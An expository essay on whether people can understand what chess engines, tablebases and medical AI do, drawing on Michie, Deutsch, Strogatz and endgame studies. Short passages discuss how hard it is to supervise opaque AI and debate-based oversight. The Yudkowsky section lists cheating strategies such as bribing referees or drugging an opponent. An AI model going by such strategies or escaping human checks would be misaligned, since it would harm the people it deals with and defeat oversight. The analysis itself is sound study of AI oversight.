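# Whether people can still understand what advanced AI does in games and medicine

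## The question, and what it means to comprehend a machine's answer

On 11 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned the last game of a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, after only 19 moves. He lost the match 2½ to 3½, the first time a machine had beaten a champion in a traditional match. Reporters asked him why he had considered the match lost a game earlier. He replied, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid" (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

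The trouble had begun in Game 2. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an article for *Time* two weeks after the match, Kasparov recalled that Deep Blue had passed over a position with a decisive short-term advantage, as if it had a human sense of danger. Chess computers of the day did not play like that. Later in the game Deep Blue blundered and left him a way to draw, but he trusted the machine's calculations and resigned without looking for it. He wanted to see printouts of the calculations, and Weber reports that he resented IBM's reluctance to show them. C.J. Tan, the leader of the IBM team, said the logs would appear in journals.

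Programs have since surpassed every human player at chess and the board game Go, and others read medical scans or suggest diagnoses from written case histories. A doctor who acts on such a diagnosis is in something like Kasparov's position when he resigned, because the machine is usually right but its reasons may be hidden. Can people still understand the machines' answers, and the reasons for them, as the machines improve?

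### How the machines reach an answer

Chess players call a program like Deep Blue an engine. It searches through the moves available, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, as deep as time allows. The lines of play multiply so fast that it must nearly always stop before the game would end. At each stopping point it computes an evaluation, a number for how good the position is for one side. It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available, and plays the move that leads to the best number. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* reprints a 1996 passage in which Kasparov gave much the same account and added that computers judged positions mainly by counting material, the pieces each side still has. The University of Alberta (1997), where one of the IBM team had studied, reported that for the 1997 match the builders raised the speed to 200 million positions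 a second, improved the evaluation and gave the program more chess knowledge.

People chose the factors used in evaluations of that kind. In *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz (2018) lists king safety, piece activity, pawn structure and control of the centre among them. A chess player can read such a list and disagree with it.

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, had no such list. It started from the rules, played millions of games against itself and adjusted a neural network according to the results. In a hundred-game match it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine, while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. (Stockfish has itself used a neural network for evaluation since 2020.)

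A neural network is a long calculation in layers. It begins with numbers that describe the input, such as the piece on each square or the brightness of each dot in a scan. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, and uses the sums to compute new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. The last layer gives the output, perhaps an evaluation of a position or a probability of disease. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the output with the desired result and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Because no person chose the weights, engineers can print out every weight and activation and still not know what any of them stands for.

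Networks that read medical images usually take in a scan and output a label without doing any search. Strogatz describes one from 2018 that checked CT scans of emergency patients for strokes, bleeding inside the skull and other critical events. It was about as accurate as human experts and 150 times faster.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For a medical case, the chain might list the symptoms, name the diseases that could explain them and give reasons for ruling some out. The model's later words depend on this chain, so it can affect the diagnosis. A doctor can read the chain, but no one can read the raw activations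 that produce each word of it, and something that influenced the diagnosis may never appear in the chain.

### What a person can grasp, and how far

Kasparov's complaints in 1997 mixed together three things that a person might want to understand. The first is the answer itself, such as a chess move or the word "haemorrhage" in a report. The second is the reasons for the answer, meaning the considerations about the position or the patient that support it. The third is the inner process of search and arithmetic that produced the answer, which Kasparov hoped to find in the printouts.

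A person can comprehend any of these at three levels. The first is to check it, or confirm that it is correct. The second is to follow it, or see why it comes out as it does in this one case. The third is to carry out the method unaided in new cases. The table applies each level to each object, for Deep Blue's quiet move in Game 2 and for a program that reports bleeding on a brain CT scan.

| Object | Level | The chess move | The diagnosis |
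|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Check | Play on from the position, or run another engine on it, and see whether the advantage lasts | Have a radiologist read the scan, or wait for surgery to confirm the bleeding |
| Answer | Follow | See, from one's own knowledge of chess, why the move is good here | See the blood on the scan and why it means a haemorrhage |
| Answer | Carry out | Find moves as good in new positions | Find such bleeding on new scans |
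| Reasons | Check | Confirm that the tempting alternative really would have allowed a counterattack | Confirm that the area the program marked really is abnormal |
| Reasons | Follow | See why that danger outweighs the gain on offer | See why the brightness and shape of the area point to fresh blood |
| Reasons | Carry out | Weigh danger against gain in the same way in the next game | Weigh the same features in the same way for the next patient |
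| Inner process | Check | Confirm from the log that the program gave this move the highest score | Run the scan through the network again and compare the numbers |
| Inner process | Follow | Trace the line of play and the scores that put this move on top | Trace which activations led from the image to the label |
| Inner process | Carry out | Do the whole search by hand | Do all the network's arithmetic by hand |

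In practice, a person can have one of these without the others. Kasparov admired the quiet move and could give a reason for it, but at the end of the same game he failed to check whether his own position was lost, which was a much simpler matter. A person's reasons for a move can also be excellent and still have nothing to do with how the machine found it. Wei repeats a legend that one move in Game 1 and another in Game 2 came from programming glitches that made Deep Blue move at random. If that were true of the move Kasparov admired, he would have supplied the sense of danger himself. The same can happen when a radiologist sees blood on a scan and assumes that the network responded to it too.

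People cannot reach the last level of understanding for the inner process. A person who examined one position a second, day and night, would need more than six years to get through the positions Deep Blue examined in one second. People may still be able to understand the reasons for a move, since a player may need only a few of those positions to see why it works.

A move and a diagnosis also need different kinds of explanation. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that an explanation of a diagnosis can refer only to the image, showing the suspicious tissue and describing its size and position. An explanation of a move must also cover what could happen next, because whether the move is good depends on what can follow it. Even a short explanation in chess may therefore contain a branching set of replies that the reader has to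 hold in mind.

### Michie's three criteria

Asking people whether they understand a machine's answer is a poor way to find out. In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed three criteria for judging learning machines, each more demanding than the last.

A machine meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. AlphaZero and nearly every other successful learning program meet it. To meet the strong criterion, the machine must also express in symbols what it has learned, for instance as if-then rules. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the machine must teach this to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the machine's training data.

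The weak criterion doesn't involve people. The strong criterion concerns the form of the output, but people may not understand a rule even when they can read its symbols. Early programs learned to classify chess endings using decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no questions. Ai and colleagues recount that these trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. Only the ultra-strong criterion concerns what people can do after seeing the output.

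It also has a built-in comparison. Ai and colleagues turn it into a measurement on new cases, which keeps people from scoring well by memorising old ones:

*effect of the explanation = accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone*

Suppose people who have seen a set of examples judge 60 per cent of new cases correctly, and people who have also read the machine's rule judge 80 per cent correctly. The rule's effect is 20 percentage points, and the second group has learned something from the machine. If the second group scores 50 per cent instead, the effect is minus 10 points and the rule has done harm, as happens in some experiments with the ultra-strong criterion.

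The test asks people to apply what they have learned to new cases, so it tests only the highest of the three levels, carrying out the method unaided. A machine could fail it even if people can check every answer it gives. Michie used a separate term, the human window, for the range of methods that need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage.

### Two opposed expectations

Forecasts of where this leads differ widely. The AI researcher Chris Olah has drawn a curve on which networks become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they grow stronger. Strogatz and the physicist David Deutsch differ most sharply.

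Strogatz wrote his essay just after DeepMind had published its full results on AlphaZero, and he thought the program had found important principles of chess that it could not yet communicate to people. He saw a precedent in the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1977 with a computer's help, and no human could check all the steps. Many mathematicians already believed the theorem and wanted to know why it was true, but they could not learn this from the proof.

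Strogatz then imagined a descendant of AlphaZero, "AlphaInfinity", that could produce proofs as elegant as AlphaZero's games and show why each theorem held. This would open a new era of insight for mathematicians and scientists, though perhaps a short one. Machines would keep getting faster while human neurons still worked on a scale of milliseconds, until people could no longer keep up: "The dawn of human insight may quickly turn to dusk." People would then treat the machine as an oracle. They could still test its predictions by experiment, but they would not understand why it was always right. In terms of the three levels, Strogatz expects people to remain able to check answers after they can no longer follow the reasons.

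David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand whatever can be explained. He gave the physicist Sean Carroll a two-part argument for this in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. The part about hardware starts from Alan Turing's 1936 description of a simple machine that, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can. Deutsch argues that brains have this property too, so speed and memory are the only limits on which programs a brain can run, and people can extend both.

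Deutsch himself calls the part about software much more controversial. Suppose the laws of physics permitted some achievement, but no program in a human brain could bring it about. That failure would be a regular, testable fact about the world, like the failure to exceed the speed of light. It would therefore amount to a law of physics forbidding the achievement, which contradicts the assumption. Deutsch concludes that whatever the laws permit is possible with enough knowledge, and that people already have the only kind of explanatory universality, which has no degrees. On his view, an artificial general intelligence might think many times faster than a person, but it could not understand anything that people could not in principle understand.

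Deutsch argues mainly against the astronomer Martin Rees, who has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the obstacle is speed or memory, he wrote, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means an obstacle that no such aid could remove, he is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

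Deutsch and Strogatz both accept that neurons are slow. Strogatz takes the slowness as fixed, while Deutsch counts the aids as part of what a person can do. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that human memory and speed can be expanded so easily. One reader of the forum post objected that when someone works with a pencil, the understanding may belong to the person and the pencil together. Deutsch does not claim that anyone could carry out a machine's method unaided. He told Patel that people would need longer than the age of the universe to solve many instances of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities.

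Deutsch doesn't offer a proof either. In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Naval (2024), he said that universality means "We can get to any idea". He added that such questions are matters for argument, because nobody can prove anything about a general intelligence without a theory of what one is. When Carroll asked for a definition of explanatory universality as rigorous as Turing's, Deutsch said there is none, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation and no formal definition could cover them all.

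## When a short explanation exists and when none does

Deutsch had no formal definition of an explanation, but for a game with fixed rules we can define something close to an explanation as a short rule that gives the right answer in every position. Some games, including Nim, have such a rule. In Nim, two players face several heaps of counters and take turns removing any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete rule for the game in 1901.

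To use it, write the size of each heap in binary and combine the sizes by exclusive-or. This means going column by column and writing 1 if an odd number of heaps have a 1 there, and 0 otherwise. If the result is zero, the player to move will lose against correct play. If it is anything else, the player to move can win by changing one heap so that the result becomes zero. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

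| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Exclusive-or | 010, which is 2 |

Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 there. Changing that digit turns 011 into 001, so the player should reduce that heap to 1. The new heaps, 1, 4 and 5, combine to zero. Of the twelve possible moves, this is the only one that wins.

The proof is short too. A move changes exactly one heap, so it changes the combined result, and a player who faces zero must leave a nonzero result. A player who faces a nonzero result can find a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column where the result has a 1. Flipping that heap's digits wherever the result has a 1 makes the heap smaller and brings the result back to zero. The result is also zero when no counters are left, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes the last counter.

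A person who has learned this rule can check any answer, follow the reasons and play perfectly without help. A complete table for three heaps of up to 1,000 counters would need about a billion entries, but the rule stays the same length however big the heaps are.

### Why most tables have no short rule

Nim is unusual. Suppose a game has *N* positions and someone labels each one a win or a loss for the player to move. There are 2^*N* ways to do this. Now suppose that people write their rules as strings of 0s and 1s in some fixed language. The number of strings shorter than *N* − *k* bits is

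1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*N*−*k*−1) = 2^(*N*−*k*) − 1.

Each string describes at most one labelling, so fewer than one labelling in 2^*k* has a rule more than *k* bits shorter than its table. For *k* = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. Nearly every possible table therefore has no description more than a few bits shorter than the table itself. The length of the shortest program that produces a table is called the table's Kolmogorov complexity.

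Chess has a short description because the rules of the game determine the label of every position. A program that contains the rules and searches every line of play to its end would, given enough time, produce the whole table. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, estimates that such a program needs about 10,000 bytes of code, roughly five pages of print. It puts the number of legal positions at 10^50, so at its figure of 10 bytes an entry the table would take up 10^51 bytes. John Tromp later estimated about 5 × 10^44 positions, which would still make the table far larger than the program. Chess is therefore very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but the five-page program would take far too long to run on any computer.

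So what chess lacks is a rule that is both short and quick. To capture this, the definition needs a time limit. For a labelling *f* and a limit of *t* steps,

*K*^*t*(*f*) = the length of the shortest program that, given any position, outputs its correct label within *t* steps.

This is a time-bounded description length. It never increases as *t* grows, because a program that finishes within a short limit also finishes within a longer one. When *t* is very small, a program may only have time to look up the answer, so it must be about as long as the table. With unlimited time, the length falls to Kolmogorov's measure. For Nim, it is already tiny when *t* is a few dozen steps. For chess, there is a well-known short program for enormous *t*, but nobody has found one for small *t* or proved that none exists.

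*High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) described a class of problems like this, for which no program is both short enough and fast enough. Michie wrote that people had mostly left such problems alone for roughly the first twenty years of computing, partly because a human expert could usually supply an acceptable approximation, for instance in scheduling transport or managing stock.

Approximation makes comprehension much easier, but only up to a point. Suppose a simple rule picks the right move in 99 per cent of four million positions, leaving 40,000 exceptions. Naming one position out of four million takes about 22 bits, so listing the exceptions one by one takes about 880,000 bits. If they follow no pattern, describing them takes far more bits than describing the rule. Chess players' rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five pawns, are short because they leave out the exceptions.

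A short rule for who wins may also be no help in winning. In Nim the rule is enough, since a player can check whether each move leaves the opponent in a lost position. In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, so "the queen wins" is an excellent short rule for the result. But after twenty aimless moves, the position may still be a win and no nearer to checkmate. The player needs to know which moves bring checkmate closer, and the pattern in those moves is much harder to find.

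### The human window

That ending was one of the first that a computer could play perfectly. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a machine work backwards through all four million or so positions and store the right move for each. These tables are now called tablebases. A program that uses one needs a lot of memory and hardly any calculation, the reverse of a program that searches from the rules.

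In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) defined his human window by measuring the length of a program's description against what a person can remember, and its number of steps against what a person can work out. Van Emden and Vellino describe the window by comparing four programs for the queen-against-rook ending in chess. They ask whether a person could run each program by hand, and separately whether its moves would make sense to that person.

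| Program | How it picks a move | Can a person run it? | Does it make sense to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Looks up the position | Yes, from a printed copy | No, an entry gives a move without a reason |
| Rules for classes of positions | Tests some features of the position and plays the move for that class | Yes, if there are few enough rules | Yes, if people recognise the features |
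| Rules for choosing a goal | Picks a smaller aim, then searches only until it is reached | Yes, if the search is shallow | Yes |
| Full search | Follows every line to the end of the game | No | Yes, it contains only the rules and the aim of winning |

Nobody can memorise the full table, and it is unintelligible even on paper. A full-search program is easy to verify, but a person's short-term memory can hold only a few layers of moves and replies, and most positions in an ending are many layers from checkmate.

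A programmer can find a compromise between a full lookup table and full search by starting from either one. A learning program can start with the table, look for features shared by all the positions that call for the same move, and replace those entries with one rule. A chess expert can start with full search and split the task into stages, such as first driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Several shallow searches take far less work than one deep one because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth.

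Van Emden and Vellino argue that the most efficient programs also lie in the middle. A search program runs faster if it stores earlier results, but each doubling of the store saves less time than the last. A table takes less room if the programmer compresses it, but each further saving requires more work in decoding. The first changes at either end therefore bring the large gains, which favours programs with moderate memory and moderate calculation. The argument is sensible for computers, but what is moderate for a computer may still be far too much for a person, and van Emden and Vellino did not ask chess players to use any of the four programs.

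*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. For example, a skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second, and English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit. At 10 bits a second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would process about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, in 80 years. A chess player with three minutes to choose a move would process 1,800 bits.

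These limits are rough, since the brain does a great deal that never shows up in behaviour and the senses take in about 100 million times as much as people act on, but they are still useful for comparison. At about 5 bits per move, the table for queen against rook takes about 20 million bits. A person could read it in a few months of full-time work, but could hardly memorise it. A table for the whole of chess would be more than 10^30 times as long as what a person could read in a lifetime.

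Some chess endings do have a method simple enough for people to understand. Shapiro's thesis described structured induction, in which a program derives rules from an expert's examples, one part of the problem at a time. People could understand his rules, unlike those of earlier programs, and the rules still classified the positions in his chess endings correctly. A success like this shows that an understandable method exists for that ending. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, because someone might later find a better set of features.

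Michie's concern extended beyond chess. Van Emden and Vellino retell his example of the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. Its mill passed hot slabs of steel through a series of rollers, each of which had to run faster than the one before, and a mistake could bring the whole line to a very costly stop. Hoogovens put a computer in charge and kept the human operators as supervisors who could override it, but the operators couldn't make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was running well, and after they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when it was going wrong.

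Michie concluded that people cannot supervise a program designed only for performance. He also concluded that designers should find out whether a task has a human window and, if it does, keep the program inside it. The operators at Hoogovens could see every change of speed but had no way to tell whether a strange one was correct or a fault.

### Answers that are easy to check

An answer can be easy to check even when the method that found it is far too complex for a person to follow. Computer scientists call the extra information that makes this possible a certificate. In the travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentioned to Patel, a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres is a certificate that such a route exists, because anyone can add up the distances. Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that no other route is shorter.

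Chess has the same asymmetry. If an engine reports a forced checkmate in two moves, the proof is its first move plus an answer to every legal reply. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a person can verify the proof in a few minutes by confirming that each of about 30 final positions is checkmate. Mate in three has about 30 × 30, or 900, lines to verify, and mate in ten has about 30^9, or 20 trillion. Real mates are often easier to verify because a check leaves the opponent only a few replies, but in the worst case the number of lines still grows exponentially with the number of moves.

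The claim that a move is the best one is usually much harder to check. A forced mate proves it, since no other move can get a better result than a win, but in an ordinary middlegame position there is no mate to show. The engine's numerical evaluation doesn't prove that its move is best. A proof would have to show that each of the other 30 or so moves leads to nothing better, covering every continuation after each one.

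Showing that a move is bad can take much less explanation. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a tournament in which grandmasters may consult Deep Fritz, a strong engine. If a grandmaster is about to blunder, the program only has to display the opponent's best reply to make the mistake obvious. If he has a reasonable move in mind and the program prefers another, displaying that other move without reasons will probably not change his mind. Proposals to supervise machines through debate, in which one machine tries to expose errors in another's answer, also depend on it being easier to point out a mistake than to prove an answer correct.

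Complexity theory makes part of this exact. A problem is in the class EXPTIME if a computer can solve every case of size *n* in at most 2^(*n*^*k*) steps, for some fixed *k*. It is EXPTIME-complete if every other problem in the class can also be translated into it quickly. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so every complete problem does too. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete. J.M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rules on repeated captures.

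It follows that no rule can determine the winner on every *n* by *n* chessboard in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. If every won position had a certificate that was quick to check, EXPTIME would equal NP, the class of problems with such certificates. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

None of this proves anything about the ordinary board, where *n* is always 8, because complexity classes describe how the work grows as *n* increases. The ordinary board has finitely many positions, so a program with a table of them could answer in a fixed number of steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a small program that does the same. It doesn't even rule out a rule for the 8 by 8 board as simple as the one for Nim, as long as that rule fails on larger boards.

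The proof also depends on allowing extremely long games. If a generalised version of the fifty-move rule limits their length, the problem falls into a class called PSPACE, for which nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. A theorem about the worst case can also depend on artificial positions that would never arise in play.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem of one fixed size is hard. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that, for one formal language of logic, any circuit that can decide the truth of every formula of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 components, more than would fit in the known universe. Nobody has proved anything similar for the 8 by 8 chessboard. People believe that perfect chess has no short, quick rule because nobody has found one in more than a century of human analysis and decades of computer analysis.

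### Narrow and rich domains

All of this assumes that the players stick to the rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article for his reference site Arbital, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. But it is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

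The companion article *rich domain* describes where this is likely to happen. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search through all the best strategies, and if people cannot easily use what they know of its workings to rule out some event or the achievement of some goal. A narrow domain lacks these features. The article orders its examples by increasing richness, starting with "logical" tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, meaning the games as defined by their rules. Next come real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

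*Real is rich* uses a real game of chess to explain why tic-tac-toe is placed above Go. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, move the pieces while nobody was looking or drug the opponent's drink. The rules of chess don't limit any of this. A person who understands every move on the board may therefore still not understand what the other player is doing.

People can fail to foresee a strategy and still understand it easily once they see it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A better player will therefore sometimes surprise the people watching. But a less capable machine could also surprise them if it searched among possibilities that people find hard to handle.

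Yudkowsky has a stronger term, strong uncontainability, for strategies that people would not recognise as working even after seeing the plan. His example is a person from the tenth century who is given the blueprint of an air conditioner and would not expect it to cool a room, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. Deutsch could accept the example, since the person could learn the physics and then understand the machine.

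Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, and a short explanation is enough for an adult to play it perfectly: complete a line if possible, block the opponent's line, make or prevent a double threat, and otherwise prefer the centre and then the corners.

Chess is too large to search exhaustively, but its rules limit what can happen. People can be certain that no machine will move a pawn backwards or force checkmate with only a king and a bishop against a lone king. Chess also has no undiscovered physics, so a player who knows the rules already has every fact that a winning line depends on. If people can't understand the line even after seeing it, the obstacle must be its length or the lack of any pattern short enough to remember. The air conditioner is therefore a poor model for an incomprehensible chess win, because there may be no single missing fact that would explain the win as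 there is for the air conditioner.

Medicine has a few rules as neat as the one for Nim. The ABO and Rh systems give eight main blood groups, and so 64 pairings of donor and recipient. For red cell transfusions, one rule covers them all: the donor's cells must not carry an A, B or RhD antigen that the recipient's cells lack. The rule allows 27 of the 64 pairings, and a nurse can apply it without a table.

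For most of medicine, nobody has a short, slow program like the one that exists for chess. There is no complete list of the human body's rules from which a computer could work out every patient's outcome, given enough time. Doctors can rarely use known biology to rule out an effect as certainly as a chess player can rule out an illegal move, and there are too many combinations of several drugs to test them all. Some medical claims have certificates, such as a biopsy that confirms a cancer. It is harder to confirm that a treatment was the best one than that a chess move was, because a doctor cannot go back and try another treatment on the same patient in the same condition.

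A correct diagnosis can also be hard to understand for either of the reasons that chess and the air conditioner illustrate. It may depend on one undiscovered biological fact, and doctors could follow it as soon as they learned that fact. Or it may depend on thousands of weak associations that together give a reliable answer but have no shorter summary. A doctor who sees only the answer cannot tell whether learning more biology would make it clear.

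## Solved chess endings: perfect play without reasons

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a tablebase gives a player the correct move in every possible position. Doctors have nothing this complete for their cases. Small endings are therefore a good place to measure how much of perfect play a person can learn.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build these tables by retrograde analysis. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. If White is trying to win, the program then proceeds as follows.

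1. It finds every position in which Black is checkmated and labels it "lost in 0".
2. It takes back each White move that could have led there. White can give mate from all the positions this produces, so it labels them "won in 1".
3. It takes back Black's moves from the positions it has just labelled as won. One bad move does not make Black's position lost, so the program checks all of Black's legal moves. Only if every one of them leads to a win for White does it label the position as lost, with the distance of Black's longest resistance.
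4. It repeats the last two steps with growing distances until a pass adds no new labels. White cannot force a win from any position still unlabelled.

A few steps from the king and rook against king ending show how the labels spread. Each row comes from taking back one move from the row above.

| White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c7 | a1 | a7 | Black | Lost in 0 (checkmate) |
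| c7 | h1 | a7 | White | Won in 1 |
| c7 | h1 | a8 | Black | Lost in 1 |
| d6 | h1 | a8 | White | Won in 2 |

In the third row Black's king has only one legal move, to a7, and that allows the mate. In the fourth row White has no immediate mate but can step to c7 and reach the third row. In general, if *W* is the distance to mate with White to move and *L* the distance with Black to move,

*W*(*p*) = 1 + the smallest *L*(*q*) that White can reach from *p*

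*L*(*q*) = the largest *W*(*p*) that Black can reach from *q*

with *L* = 0 at checkmate. A capture or a promotion leads into a different ending, so the program needs the tables for those endings first. Some tables count the moves to checkmate and others only the moves to the next capture or promotion, which is why published lengths for the same ending sometimes differ.

Nothing in this procedure resembles a chess idea. The finished table holds distances, so a player who asks why a move is best can learn only that the other moves lead to larger distances.

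A person can test any entry in the table against its neighbours with the two formulas, but this doesn't prove that the whole table is correct, because a programming error in the rules for moving a piece could produce a table that is consistent but wrong. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known way to validate a table was to compare it with another built from scratch. When they moved their own software to a new type of computer, they found discrepancies between the two systems that took five months to resolve.

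### Queen against rook

Ken Thompson showed his table for queen against rook in 1977. Chess books treated the ending as a win that any competent player could manage, but masters who tried to beat the table's defence couldn't. The table often moved the rook far from its king, although textbooks advised keeping the two together, and the masters' usual methods stopped working.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and the reigning United States champion, bet that he could win within 50 moves. In tournament play, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne started from a position in which perfect play wins the rook in 31 moves. After 45 moves, he saw that he could not win in time. He studied the ending, then played a second game and captured the rook on the 50th move.

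In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) plotted the remaining distance to the win after each move in both of Browne's games. This measures play much more finely than the result does. If a position is 20 moves from the win and the player's move leaves it 24 moves away, the table shows exactly how large the mistake was, even though the position is still winning. Jansen measured the errors in 24 master games this way and compared them with those of a player who moves at random. He also tested players' rules of thumb, such as giving check whenever possible, by counting how often each rule helped at each distance from the win.

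He then used what he had learned about human play to build a new defender. It had the table, but instead of always choosing the move that held out longest, it chose moves that people were likely to answer badly. His subjects made larger errors on average against it than against an ordinary table program. So the distance to a win in the table does not measure how hard a position is for a person. Two positions can both be 20 moves from the win, and a player may find the way by habit in one and fail to find it in the other.

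### Roycroft and the two bishops

Browne had only a few weeks to prepare for his bet. Michie wanted to know what a dedicated expert could do with months of study, so he needed an ending that nobody had already learned from books. Thompson had computed one in 1983, two bishops against a knight. Most players believed that a careful defender could draw it. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defence in 1851 in which the king and knight shelter near a corner, and for more than a century no one had shown how to overcome it. Thompson's table covered some 250 million positions and showed that White, with the bishops, nearly always wins, though the win can take 66 moves.

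The subject was John Roycroft, an English specialist in endgame studies whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar. He first studied the ending for months without the table, working from a little published analysis and his own ideas. Michie's group later tested how well he could play it.

Roycroft divided the winning process into five phases. Roughly, White frees his pieces, Black takes shelter in the Kling and Horwitz corner, White forces him out, Black's king and knight move around the open board while White keeps them from settling in another corner, and White finally traps them at the edge. Roycroft could explain what White was trying to achieve in most of this, but not in the long fourth phase. The moves there are correct, and the table shows that each one shortens the distance to the win, but he could find no common pattern that would let a player choose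 the next move.

Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded from the tests that Roycroft was unable to master the whole ending but had achieved at least partial mastery. One person's results are not enough to establish the limit of human ability. But Roycroft was exceptionally well qualified, and it is hard to think of many people who would have done better with the same preparation.

A player with partial mastery may still win, because winning doesn't require finding the shortest path. Someone who judged only by results could therefore mistake a player with large gaps in understanding for a highly competent one. Only a comparison with the table shows how many moves the player wasted.

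By contrast, Roycroft had completely mastered rook against knight, where the longest wins take 27 moves to capture the knight. Length cannot fully explain the difference, since Browne struggled with an ending whose longest wins are only a few moves longer. In rook against knight, a player can describe the aim at nearly every stage, usually to separate the knight from its king and then trap it, and can test progress by calculating a few moves ahead.

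Michie's group then chose two bishops against queen, an ending they expected to be even harder to understand, with about a hundred million positions after allowing for symmetry. They took a winning line of maximum length from the table and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the group not to make public use of their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the difficulty had awed the other ten. Those ten may just have been busy, so their silence proves little, but the request from the three who replied is stronger evidence that the ending was hard to understand.

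### The longest wins

Tables have grown much larger since then. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece win, with rook and knight against two knights, that takes 243 moves to reach the first decisive capture. In 2012 a group at Moscow State University completed the seven-piece tables, which filled about 140 terabytes. The longest forced checkmate in them takes 549 moves. Nobody has a full set for eight pieces, but Marc Bourzutschky has computed part of it, mainly endings in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. He has reported a win that needs 584 moves before it turns into a simpler ending.

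The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's wins and judged that a grandmaster would be no better at them than someone who had learned the game the day before. The pieces circle for hundreds of moves without visible progress. A strong player can confirm that each move is legal and can follow the last stretch, where a piece is captured or the king is trapped, but has to trust the table for everything before that.

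Krabbé's remark is an impression, and no one has trained grandmasters on these endings for months, as Roycroft trained on his. But a person who could not explain one phase of a 66-move win has little chance of explaining a win eight times as long, unless someone finds a much better way to describe it.

### Turning tables into rules

A table might still contain patterns that people can learn but don't notice unaided. Programmers have tried to extract such patterns since the 1970s. Their usual tool was ID3, an algorithm that takes labelled examples, each described by a list of features, and builds a decision tree. At each branch it picks the feature that best separates the labels.

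An ordinary learning program makes an informed guess about cases it hasn't seen. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) pointed out that a table removes this uncertainty, because the examples can cover every case. The rule the program learns is then a shorter replacement for the facts in the table. The program can test the rule on the entire table, and each position the rule gets wrong becomes a new example.

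For the ending of king and pawn against king, Shapiro split the question of who wins into five smaller ones, such as whether the pawn can reach the far side before the defending king catches it. A harder ending, with a white pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against a rook, needed nine smaller problems arranged in four levels. Most of these have names that a chess player would recognise, such as a double attack, a threatened mate, a king in check, or a skewer, in which a rook attacks a king that must step aside and expose the piece behind it. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples for each small problem, and the program built a small decision tree from them. The combined rule classified every position correctly, in an ending that players of international master standard find difficult.

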